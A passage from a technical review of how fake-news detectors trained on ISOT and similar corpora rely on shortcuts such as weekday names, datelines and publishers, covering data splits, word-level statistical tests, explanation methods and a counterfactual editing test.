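A random split assigns each article to the training or test set by chance. Both sets then contain a similar mix of publishers, topics and months, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. Each of the other splits separates the two sets by publisher, topic or year.

| Split | What stays the same | What a fall in the score can expose |
|---|---|---|
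| Random | Publishers, topics, events and period | None of these shortcuts |
| Chronological | Most publishers and their habits | Reliance on people, events and dates from the training period |
| Topic-disjoint | Often the publishers and the period | Reliance on the names and vocabulary of particular subjects |
| Source-disjoint | Topics, events and period | Recall of particular publishers |

A classifier that relies on weekday names could still score well on all four tests. A news agency that names weekdays also does so in its later reports and in those on other subjects, and other agencies do the same. A source-disjoint split would expose the shortcut only if some of the new reliable publishers seldom named weekdays, or some of the new unreliable ones often did.

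Researchers can also split collections of tweets by event, so that no event appears in both the training and test sets. They can also test a detector on an entirely different dataset, which usually changes the publishers, topics and labelling method all at once.

### New topics in ISOT

For his topic-disjoint test, Verma trained classifiers on Reuters' political reports and on the fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". He tested them on Reuters' world news and on the three remaining fake categories. Of the 11,024 test articles, 11.9% were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split.

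A smaller share of fake articles lowers F1 by itself. To remove that effect, Verma drew random subsets of the real test articles to bring the share of fake articles back to 46.1%, and averaged F1 over 20 draws. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random fake article above a random real one.

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
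|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 with 46.1% fake articles | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| F1 at the best possible cut-off | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points. About three quarters of that drop came from the smaller share of fake articles, which leaves 4.8 points. The classifier still caught 95% of the fake articles, but it flagged about 5.5% of the real ones as fake, compared with 0.6% in the random split.

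Average precision fell by 5.2 points, but it depends on the share of fake articles as well as on ranking ability. Verma treats the whole fall as a real loss of ranking ability. The AUC, which does not depend on the share of fake articles, fell by only 1.2 points. That still means the classifier put about 1.3% of the pairs of real and fake articles in the wrong order, up from 0.05%.

DistilBERT did much worse. It caught nearly every fake article, but it also flagged about 77% of Reuters' world reports. Its validation F1 was 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the same topics as the training articles, so validation did not reveal the failure. A better cut-off would have raised its F1 to about 0.80, but a developer would need labelled articles on the new topics to find it. Verma repeated the test with five random seeds, and F1 averaged 0.2575. Even the seed with the highest average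 precision, 0.9232, did worse than the linear classifier.

These errors are some evidence that weekdays were not DistilBERT's main clue. Weekdays presumably appear about as often in Reuters' world reports as in its political ones. If DistilBERT had relied mainly on weekdays or other agency habits, it should have labelled most of the world reports real.

Subject matter and place names are more likely explanations. All the real training articles were about politics, mainly in the US, while the broad fake category "News" may have included stories from abroad. If so, DistilBERT could have learned to treat foreign names as signs of fake news, although in the full corpus they are probably signs of real news. Verma did not check which words caused the errors.

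He acknowledges that the split changes several things at once, since ISOT's subject categories also reflect website section and collection time. The split also doesn't test a new reliable publisher.

DistilBERT's limit of 256 word pieces may have contributed to the failure on new topics. Verma rules this out because doubling the limit barely changed the score, but he doubled it only for the random split, where the score was already almost perfect.

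### Later articles

For the chronological test, Verma trained on the earliest 70% of the articles, validated on the next 10% and tested on the latest 20%. The linear classifier's average precision was 0.9964, almost the same as in the random split. With the usual share of fake articles, its F1 was 0.9914, slightly above the 0.9905 in the random split. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9985.

This seems to conflict with the test by Thibault and colleagues, where the date alone gave a macro F1 of 87.7% on ISOT. If dates predict the labels that well, one might expect a classifier to do poorly on articles from a later period.

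This is partly because Verma kept only articles from the period that both classes cover. This removed about 2,000 of the 38,826 articles in the cleaned corpus, including any from periods with only fake articles.

Fake articles were still much rarer in the final fifth of the shared period than before it. A forest that receives only dates can use this difference if its training set includes articles from the same weeks as the test set, but a chronological split leaves it no such examples. Verma's classifiers perform almost as well on later articles because they rely on the text, and Reuters' house style, including its use of weekday names, stays much the same throughout the period.

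Time also had little effect in larger collections of articles. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 2018 edition of NELA and tested it on each month of the 2019 edition. Its accuracy showed no clear relation to the time between the training and test articles. They caution that a longer gap, or an event as large as the Covid-19 pandemic, might change the result.

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduced a benchmark of articles from several years, labelled by publisher. Differences between years within the same publisher mattered less than expected, while detectors had particular trouble with new classes of publisher. Both results are consistent with detectors relying on publishers' lasting habits, but the paper did not test weekdays.

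Time matters much more for rumours on social media. *It's about Time* gives these macro F1 scores for BERT, in per cent.

| Collection | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo (Chinese) | 91.2 | 87.5 |

In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from periods that do not overlap. A single cut-off date would have left too few examples of one class in the test set, so the researchers sorted each class by date and split it separately.

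Some of the drop in accuracy could come from near-identical posts, which a random split often divides between the training and test sets. In the random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts closely resembled a training post, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. It also classified 102 of the other 114 correctly, or 89%. In the chronological split, it classified 85 of 148 correctly, or 57%. Near-copies therefore explain little of the drop, and unfamiliar events are a likelier cause.

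### New publishers

A source-disjoint split is impossible for ISOT, but Zhou and colleagues made one from the 2018 edition of NELA. They randomly assigned each website, with all its articles, to the training, validation or test set. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Model and input | Accuracy on familiar sites | Accuracy on new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% |
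| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

The figures for new sites are averages over five splits of the websites. RoBERTa, given full articles, scored over 90% on the best split and below 60% on the worst. It was most accurate on the sites most similar to training sites with the same label. A single source-disjoint test can therefore give a misleading result if the new sites are unusually similar to the training sites or unusually different from them.

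RoBERTa's errors also depended on the subject. Sports words were typical of the titles it classified correctly, and political words were typical of those it got wrong. The average over all subjects may therefore overstate how well it classifies political news, the main subject of ISOT.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about 17 points on new sites, to 80%. That is still far better than guessing, so some of what it learned applied to new publishers. It may have learned signs of careless reporting, conventions that many reliable outlets share, or both. If a training site and a test site both republish agency reports, for example, weekday names would help classify articles from both. The accuracy figures don't show how much the model used weekday names.

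Verhoeven and colleagues found that detectors did worse on publishers with fewer articles in the data. Detectors could therefore misclassify articles from a small local newspaper more often than those from a national one, even if both newspapers are equally reliable.

### New events

Wu and Hooi compared eight rumour detectors on familiar and new events. Four used only the text, and the others also used information such as how posts spread between users. The posts had four possible labels in equal or nearly equal numbers, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across the eight detectors, with each detector's accuracy averaged over 20 runs.

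| Collection | Events in both sets | New events in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Wu and Hooi report a loss of over 40 points on the first two collections and over 20 on PHEME. The loss may be smaller on PHEME because its posts are labelled individually, so event words are less closely tied to one label. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of place names such as Ferguson from that of other event words. PHEME also covers only nine events, so each test depends on very few of them.

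Separating the events can leave other shortcuts in place. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on the number of replies and reposts each post received and the length of time they covered. It was 55.6% accurate on new events in Twitter16, better than any of the eight detectors. The forest could probably use these counts and times to identify which of the earlier collections in Twitter16 a post came from.

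### Other datasets

Verma also trained his classifiers on all 38,826 articles in the cleaned ISOT corpus and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR. He counted statements with the three lowest truthfulness ratings as fake and those with the three highest as real.

| Classifier | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 | 52.4% |
| Passive-aggressive (selected linear classifier) | 0.562 | 54.1% |
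| DistilBERT | 0.569 | 54.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of fake statements and the share of real statements that a classifier labels correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. All three classifiers had an ordinary accuracy below 56.4%, which is what labeling every statement real would achieve.

Verma calls this the decisive test, but the limitations he lists make it less so. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, so the length and type of text changed along with the source. Short quotations from politicians also have no datelines and probably seldom name a weekday, so the test can't show how those words affect the classification of an unfamiliar news article.

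LIAR is also hard for classifiers trained on it. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* removed the two middle grades and trained twelve models on LIAR, yet the best reached only 69.7%. A classifier trained on ISOT was therefore unlikely to do well on LIAR.

Tests on other collections of articles are closer to ordinary use. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy and Koulouri (2022) used four collections of political news, mostly from around the 2016 US election. They combined five ways of representing the text with six algorithms, trained every combination on one collection and tested it on the other three. The table gives the average accuracy.

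| Training collection | Articles | Same collection | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 6,060 | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake News Competition | 20,800 | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (political part) | 422 | 54% | 54% |

Hoy and Koulouri summarise the losses as around 50%. The table shows losses of 43, 34 and 54 points for the first three collections. Models trained on the small FakeNewsNet set could not lose much, because they were barely better than guessing even on their own collection.

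A model that had learned nothing useful would get about half the articles right, so an accuracy of 36% suggests that this model's clues often indicated the wrong label. In the competition data, "Mr", "Ms" and "York" counted towards fake, while "Hillary", "October" and "2016" counted towards real. The last three counted towards fake in Kaggle Fake or Real.

Hoy and Koulouri suggest that this reversal of keywords may explain the low score, but they don't consider whether the labels were reversed. "Mr" and "Ms" are typical of formal newspaper style, so a labelling mistake seems plausible, but "Breitbart" also counted towards fake, which fits the stated labels better. If the labels were reversed, the models' accuracy on the other collections would be about 64%, and the loss would be 26 points instead of 54. The averages for models trained on the other collections would change too, because they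 include tests on this one.

The same study provides independent evidence on weekdays. Hoy and Koulouri trained a logistic regression on ISOT and applied LIME to its verdicts on 100 articles outside the training data. LIME estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict. They then counted which words most often pushed a verdict towards "real".

| Word | Count |
|---|---|
| Reuters | 52 |
| Washington | 19 |
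| Wednesday | 13 |
| Tuesday | 11 |
| Friday | 6 |
| Thursday | 5 |

The same four weekdays appear among Verma's twenty most heavily weighted words. Two analyses therefore found that ISOT classifiers use weekdays, although both used logistic regression and the same corpus. The weekdays mattered even though the name "Reuters" was still in the text and gave the model a much stronger clue.

The date words "2016" and "October" were also among the main keywords in both Kaggle collections, and "November" and "Sunday" were on the lists for the competition data. Hoy and Koulouri did not repeat the tests without these words, so the words' share of the losses is unknown. For models trained on ISOT, the missing Reuters name could account for much of the loss, as in the tests by Kishi and colleagues.

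Detectors can fail on other datasets even without datelines. The models in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* received only titles or single statements, which seldom name a day. Four of the six transformers were 99.9% accurate on ISOT titles. But on most datasets they had not been trained on, the transformers' F1 was close to 50, which the researchers equate with guessing.

One study concludes that older methods carry over better to other datasets, especially AdaBoost, which combines many very simple decision trees. After training on ISOT, LIAR or a Kaggle collection, AdaBoost had an F1 of at least 74.8 on FakeNewsNet and on a collection of Covid-19 news.

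Most items in FakeNewsNet and the Covid-19 collection are true, which makes that result less impressive. If F1 was calculated for the true class, a program that labelled everything true would score about 86 on FakeNewsNet and 80 on the Covid-19 collection. The researchers infer that AdaBoost labelled many of the statements true. Only 20% of the FakeNewsNet titles contained any of the words that the ISOT-trained version used.

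### Language models as detectors

Developers can also ask a large language model whether an article is true. Prompting does not train the model on ISOT's labels, so it does not teach the model that "Wednesday" goes with real articles. But ISOT's articles date from 2015 to 2018, before any current model was trained, and the model's general training data may have included the articles, later fact-checks of them or the dataset itself. A high score could therefore reflect recall instead of judgement.

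News published after a model's training data ends provides a better test. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) presents a method in which language models debate whether a report is true, and tests it with GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025. The paper gives June 2024 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o was 74.5% accurate with a simple prompt and 83.9% accurate with the debate. Calling every item real would have been 57.4% accurate.

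The researchers found no word-for-word matches between the 254 fake items and sources indexed before June 2024, so recall of exact texts is unlikely to explain the result. However, the check would miss an old rumour in new words, and they report no such check for the real items. The experiment also didn't vary dates or places.

*LiveFact* (2026) is a benchmark designed to account for time. Its December 2025 version contains 4,222 claims, split almost equally among real, fake and ambiguous, and provides models with evidence for judging each claim. Some models answered "ambiguous" even when the evidence contradicted the claim, and others refused to answer. Failing to use the evidence is a different problem from relying on a weekday or a city.

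Some indirect evidence suggests that dates can affect what a language model recalls. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, help it recall facts that change over time. Disabling these heads impaired recall of those facts but had almost no effect on recall of facts that stay the same. A year in an article could therefore change which facts the model uses to judge it.

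A good detector should take the year into account, because "Barack Obama is the US president" was true in 2012 and false in 2018. Relying on the year is therefore not necessarily a shortcut. A clearer sign of a shortcut would be a verdict that changed when someone replaced "last night" with "on Wednesday" in a report about an event that happened on Wednesday night.

No published study seems to have tested a large language model as a detector, whether prompted or fine-tuned, by making such a change or by changing only the city in a dateline. Fine-tuning a larger model on ISOT would not solve the problem with ISOT's publisher-level labels. Verma leaves open whether larger models would fail more or less badly than DistilBERT on new topics.

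## How to detect the shortcut in a corpus or a model

Tests on new publishers and topics rarely show which words a detector relied on. Researchers can look for those words in the corpus, which requires only the texts and their labels, and then in the trained model. Baselines given only common keywords, dates or subject fields are a quick first check of a corpus, but they don't show how strongly each word correlates with a label. The next step is therefore to test the words one at a time.

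### Testing each word in the corpus

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple statistical test. For each word, one takes the n articles that contain it and calculates p, the share of them that carry the fake label. If the word has no link with the label, p should be close to p0, the share of fake articles in the whole corpus. The test gives the distance between the two in standard errors:

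z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

This z is a test statistic, unrelated to the classifier score z in logistic regression. In the cleaned ISOT corpus, p0 is 0.461. The table gives worked examples for two invented words.

| | A weekday | A city |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that contain the word | 5,000 | 12 |
| Share of them labelled fake | 20% | 0% |
| Standard error | 0.0070 | 0.144 |
| z | −37 | −3.2 |

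Both values are negative, so both words are associated with real news. For a single word with no link to the label, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so testing 50,000 such words would produce about 2,500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about ±4.9. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% level and about 28,000 words, which gives a similar threshold.

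The weekday far exceeds the threshold, but the city doesn't reach it. A word with no link to the label would appear in 12 real articles and no fake ones about once in 1,700 tries, so about 30 of 50,000 such words would show this pattern by chance. The city may still be linked to the label, but 12 articles are too few to show it. A city that occurs only in real articles has to occur in nearly 30 before the test flags it.

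Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's share of texts containing the word and its share of all texts. This measure would rank the city above the weekday, because 100% of the articles that mention the city are real, compared with 80% of those that mention the weekday. Gardner and colleagues point out that such rankings favour words that occur only once or twice, so researchers had to choose an arbitrary minimum frequency. The z-test accounts for frequency directly.

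The z-statistic has the opposite weakness with very common words. If a word occurs in 20,000 articles and 44% of them are fake, z is about −6.0, well past the threshold, although the word barely changes the odds. For this reason, p is worth reporting alongside z. The number of flagged words also grows with the size of the corpus. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a 24% sample of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, than in the full set, so the count is a poor way to compare corpora of different sizes.

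The formula also assumes that the articles are independent, but news articles often aren't. If the corpus held three copies of each of the 12 articles about the city, z would be −5.5 and the city would pass the threshold. Several reports on one event can have a similar effect. Researchers should remove duplicates first and count each article once, however often it repeats the word. Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence, which makes little difference in single sentences but would matter in a long article that names a city ten times.

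### Genuine and spurious words

A word can be significant without being spurious. If a corpus contains many stories about a "miracle cure" and nearly all of them are false, the phrase would get a high z, but it might remain a reasonable warning sign in new articles from other publishers. The test detects a link between a word and the label but doesn't show where the link came from.

Gardner and colleagues take a stricter view of tasks that require understanding language. They argue that no single word should reveal the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. Even "amazing" in a film review may be sarcastic or negated. They therefore consider every link between one word and the label spurious, even if it also holds outside the dataset. They accept that a classifier built only to sort reviews accurately could make good use of "amazing". The disagreement is about the classifier's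 purpose, and a fake-news detector could be built either to understand language or only to sort articles accurately.

Weekdays are easy to judge, since hardly anyone would defend them as evidence of truth. But a list of thousands of flagged words will include many that are less clear, and someone has to sort them. Wang and Culotta call a word's link with the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Two annotators applied this definition to words from film reviews, book reviews, online comments and tweets, and agreed on 96% of them. Most disagreements concerned slang and abbreviations.

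To reduce the manual work, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to predict these judgements. For each sentence that contains the word, their software takes up to five words on either side and looks for the most similar context around a different word. It then compares the labels of the two sentences:

τ = (1/N) Σ (y − y*)

Here N is the number of matched sentences, y is the original sentence's label, and y* is its match's label. Labels are either 1 or −1. One match for "under the direction of spielberg" was "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, so this pair contributes 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which was negative, so this pair contributes 2. The second classifier combines τ with other features, such as how close the matches are.

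Its AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.823 across the four datasets, where random guessing would give 0.5. When it was trained on one dataset and applied to a related one, the AUC was 0.699 to 0.744. That is good enough to rank the more suspicious words first, but not to replace the annotators.

Wang and Culotta tested sentiment and toxicity, which a reader can usually judge from the sentence. Truth is harder to judge this way. Most people would call "wednesday" and "washington" spurious, but they might disagree about "said", "minister" or "video", so agreement could well be below 96%.

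The matching could also go wrong in ISOT. If the closest match for "The Senate voted on Wednesday" is another Reuters sentence with "Thursday", the labels agree and "wednesday" looks spurious, as it should. If the closest match is "The Senate voted today" from a flagged website, the labels differ and "wednesday" mistakenly looks genuine. That difference comes from the publishers, and the method cannot correct for it unless the corpus contains both labels from the same publisher.

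### From the corpus to the model

Researchers can check whether a linear classifier uses a spurious word by looking up the word's weight. Verma notes, however, that his linear model cannot represent word order beyond pairs of neighbouring words. Researchers therefore can't tell from its weights whether a transformer trained on the same articles uses, say, a weekday's position in the first sentence.

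Gardner and colleagues probed two transformers, RoBERTa and ALBERT, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each model a single word as input and recorded the probability of each label. They then compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label to the 50 with the lowest.

On SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words did. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. The high-z words included common ones such as "for", "to" and "there", so a common word can influence a model even if its link to a label is weak.

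One could quickly test a fake-news detector in the same way by giving it only the word "Wednesday". But Gardner and colleagues caution that single words are unnatural inputs and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence. The difference would be even larger for a detector trained on 400-word articles.

### How explanation methods score words

Explanation methods start with the intact article and estimate how much each word contributed to the model's prediction. Three are common in fake-news research.

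LIME makes many altered copies of the article, each with a random selection of words hidden or deleted, and records the detector's score for each copy. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payout among players. Suppose a detector gives an article a 50% probability of being real without "Washington" and "Wednesday", 80% with either word and 85% with both. Adding "Washington" first raises the probability by 30 points, while adding it second raises it by 5. Its Shapley value is the average, 17.5 points. "Wednesday" also gets 17.5, and together they account for the full rise of 35.

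LIME would give each word between 5 and 17.5 points in this example, depending on how heavily it weights copies close to the original. Deleting one word would lower the probability by only 5 points. The methods measure different things, so their results differ even with two words and no measurement error. An article with 400 different words has 2^400 possible selections, so SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample.

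Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of the model. It starts from a baseline, such as a blank text, and moves in small steps towards the article's word vectors. At each step it calculates the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each word's vector. The word's score is:

(x − b) · (average gradient between b and x)

Here x is the word's vector in the article and b is its vector in the baseline. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight. With a baseline of zero, "wednesday" in the earlier full-length article would again score −0.23. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the path from b to x, so the result depends on the baseline.

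Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, applied all three methods to a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes text word by word, both trained on ISOT. They replaced the top-ranked words with blank padding, one after another, and counted how many replacements it took to change the network's prediction.

| Method | Convolutional network | LSTM |
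|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| LIME | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| SHAP | 4.9 | 9.5 |

The count stops at a fixed number of words, so the LSTM figures may understate how many words are needed. About five words were enough for the convolutional network, in articles of up to 750 words. That would fit a network that relies on a few publisher marks, such as the Reuters tag, but Siwek and colleagues do not list the words. They also don't mention removing the tag, and one of their example articles still contains Reuters' name.

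They conclude that explanations make detectors more transparent, but their measures support only the narrower claim that the methods find words the network responds to. Their SHAP scores for single words are rough because they used only 100 altered copies of each article. They also acknowledge that padding produces unnatural texts, to which the LSTM may react oddly.

### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

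Checking whether an explanation is right requires a model whose shortcut is already known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such models by planting invented tokens in three collections of film reviews and online comments. They added copies of existing texts, equal to 20% of each collection, with the tokens inserted and the labels set to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

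They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with the planted tokens, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data got 50%. A good explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for film reviews of about 200 words. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, it includes two simpler methods based on the gradient at the review itself. One uses the gradient's length and the other uses the mean of its components.

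| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
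| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Changing only the baseline lowered the score of integrated gradients from almost perfect to 0.28 for a single token in BERT. Gradient length worked best for BERT but missed about half the tokens in the two-token rules for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP.

The two-token rules resemble date and place cues more closely than the single token does. A dateline is a city followed by an agency, and "Wednesday" may matter more after "said on". Each complete rule always determined the label. A single token from a two-token rule did not, because Bastings and colleagues also inserted such tokens at random into some of the original texts without changing the labels. Real weekday names are weaker clues than the complete rules, and a model uses them along with many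 others, so the methods will probably do worse on them.

The same protocol would be easy to run on ISOT. A researcher could plant an invented city name, confirm that the detector has learned it, and see which explanation method ranks it first. That would show which method to trust for this detector before anyone uses the method to look for real city names.

### What explanations miss in news data

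In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested LIME and integrated gradients on Brazilian fake news. They trained four versions of BERTimbau, a Portuguese transformer, on two collections, with and without stop words. They picked 37 to 40 articles from each model's results, deleted up to five of the top-ranked words from each article, and recorded the model's average confidence in its predictions.

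Deleting the words that LIME or integrated gradients ranked highest usually changed the models' confidence little. In one model, removing all five of LIME's top words lowered confidence only from 0.9679 to 0.9597. With integrated gradients, confidence mostly stayed above 0.92 in three of the four models and fell from 0.93 to about 0.90 in the fourth.

The one exception was a model trained with stop words on the FakeRecogna collection. Its confidence was 0.9719 after three of LIME's words were removed and 0.4973 after the fourth was removed. Vicentini and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME was more reliable for that model, but they don't explain why the fourth word should matter so much more than the first three.

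The changes may be small because the explanation methods picked the wrong words, or because they picked important words that many others could replace. Vicentini and colleagues favour the view that the models weigh the text as a whole, but they also say the explanations may be incomplete. Verma's deletion tests on ISOT also suggest that clues overlap, although he retrained the classifier after each deletion. Deleting a few top words therefore can't show on its own whether an explanation is wrong.

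In one example from Vicentini and colleagues, a model wrongly labelled a true article as fake, and integrated gradients marked the Brazilian city of Sobral as a word that counted towards fake. They suggest that a spurious correlation or earlier false stories about the city may explain this. LIME's explanation for the same article emphasised other words, such as "Ouça" ("listen") and "picareta" ("crook"). Nobody replaced the city's name to see whether the verdict changed, so Sobral is only a possible shortcut.

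Bašić and colleagues' SHAP analysis missed nearly all the publishers' names. They had a better standard of comparison because the weights of their logistic regression are known. Of the top 50 entries in SHAP's ranking, 32 were not in the classifier's top 50 by weight, and 20 of those 32 were function words such as "at" and "the" or combinations of them. "The" ranked 6,557th by weight. They conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

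That conclusion goes too far, because the two rankings measure different things. For a linear classifier, SHAP multiplies a word's weight by the difference between its value in the article and its average value. Bašić and colleagues then averaged the absolute values of these results over all articles. A publisher's name with a large weight may occur in only 2% of articles and contribute almost nothing in the rest, so its average is low. A word like "the" has a small weight, but its value varies from article to article, so its average can be higher.

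The same formula may explain another result that they consider impossible, in which a single word counts towards "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another. A word contributes in the opposite direction when it is absent or less frequent than usual. Researchers should still also average over only the articles that contain the word, because an average over all articles can hide a cue that decides the verdict in a few.

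Explanation methods can reveal weekdays, as Hoy and Koulouri's LIME analysis of ISOT did with four of them. But a researcher who sees "Wednesday" on a list still has to recognise it as a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how well people do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, so that the models learned to rely on it.

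In a user study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people judged whether a model that identifies dog breeds was ready for use. Only some were told in advance which false cues might be present. One of the three kinds of explanation tested helped these participants detect that the model relied on a false cue, but only when the cue was visible. None helped the other participants. In a separate comparison, the researchers found that some explanation methods highlighted an added cue even in models that did not use it.

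*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all kinds of methods in that setting. Neither result carries over directly to news, where the cue is an ordinary word instead of a mark on a picture. A weekday is easy to overlook because it is so ordinary, but someone who already suspects weekdays can test them directly.

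### A counterfactual test for dates and places

For weekdays, months, cities and datelines, a counterfactual test could work as follows.

1. Choose articles that the detector did not see in training. Include both labels and, if possible, publishers outside the corpus.
2. Make one kind of edit at a time and leave the rest of the article unchanged.
3. Make a matching number of edits to neutral words in a second copy of each article.
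4. Run the original and both edited copies through the same detector, without retraining it.
5. Compare how often the verdict changes and how far the score moves.

The choice of edit determines what the result means. The invented Senate report gives these examples.

| Edit | Result | What a change in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the weekday | "voted on Thursday" | The detector treats some weekdays differently from others |
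| Delete the weekday | "voted to extend" | The presence of a weekday matters |
| Swap a month | "in May" for "in March" | Some months matter more, perhaps because of the collection period |
| Swap the city in the dateline | "CHICAGO (Reuters) -" | Some cities matter more than others |
| Delete the agency's name | "WASHINGTON - The Senate" | The agency's name matters |
| Delete the whole dateline | "The Senate voted" | The city, the agency or both matter |

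Swapping one weekday for another can miss the shortcut. If a linear classifier gives "wednesday" and "thursday" the same weight of −6, and the two words are about equally common, replacing one with the other barely changes the score, even if the detector depends heavily on weekdays. The test therefore needs deletions or added weekdays as well as swaps. Replacing "on Wednesday" with "today" is a poor substitute for deletion, because "today" may itself push the score towards fake.

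### Keeping the facts and the grammar

An edit should not change whether the story is true. If the Senate voted on Wednesday, changing the day to Thursday makes the report false, and a detector with access to other evidence could correctly change its prediction. Deleting the day avoids this problem, as does replacing it with an equivalent date, such as changing "on Wednesday" to "on March 15" in a report from March 2017.

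If a swap is necessary, all the dates in the article have to remain consistent. Otherwise, a language model may react to the contradiction between "March 15, 2017" and "Thursday" rather than to the weekday. Names such as "Black Friday", "Super Tuesday" and "The Washington Post" should stay as they are.

Cities need more care, because moving a Senate vote to Ankara makes the story absurd. It is safer to change a dateline, or a passing mention that doesn't affect the main claim, and to choose a city in the same country. Even then, a new dateline such as "CHICAGO" slightly changes the claim about where the reporter was. For a strict test, researchers can write matching pairs of short reports about invented events that would be equally plausible in either city.

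### Measuring the effect

The flip rate is the share of articles whose verdict changes. The mean score change also records smaller effects:

flip rate = changed verdicts / N

mean score change = Σ (score after − score before) / N

Log-odds are better than probabilities for the second measure, because averaging probabilities would make the same effect look large in one set of articles and negligible in another. For example, raising the log-odds of "real" by 0.5 moves an article from 50% to 62%, but another only from 99.8% to 99.9%. It also helps to report changes from real to fake, which harm honest writers, separately from changes from fake to real, which help forgers.

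The neutral copies are needed because any edit can move the score a little. Their edits should change words that are about as common as the tested words and in similar positions, but have a z close to zero in the corpus. If the test deletes a dateline, the neutral copy should lose an equally long phrase near the beginning. This matters for DistilBERT in Verma's setup because the model reads only the first 256 word pieces, so deleting a few of them brings in words from further down the article.

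Suppose that deleting weekdays changes the verdict on 24 of 1,000 articles and the neutral edits change it on 9, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test can check whether this difference could be chance, using only the articles whose verdict changed under one edit but not the other. If 2 verdicts changed under both edits, 22 changed only when the weekdays were deleted and 7 only under the neutral edit. The statistic is (22 − 7) / √(22 + 7), or about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

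Researchers can also add the cue to articles and measure its effect with what Adebayo and colleagues call a "spurious score". For news, they could take articles that lack a dateline and that the detector labels fake, add a dateline to each, and calculate the share it then labels real. Adebayo and colleagues treated a share above 0.85 as clear dependence on the cue and a share below 0.1 as none. Adding a weekday to long articles would probably give a score below 0.1 even if the detector used weekdays, so these thresholds suit strong cues, such as an agency's tag, better than weak ones.

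### When the verdict does not change

A detector may rely on the words even if its flip rate is zero. Zero changes in 1,000 articles are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, an article's other clues can keep the verdict the same. If an article's log-odds of being real are 6 and its weekdays contribute 0.7, deleting the weekdays leaves 5.3, and the detector still classifies the article as real. The mean score change would reveal this dependence.

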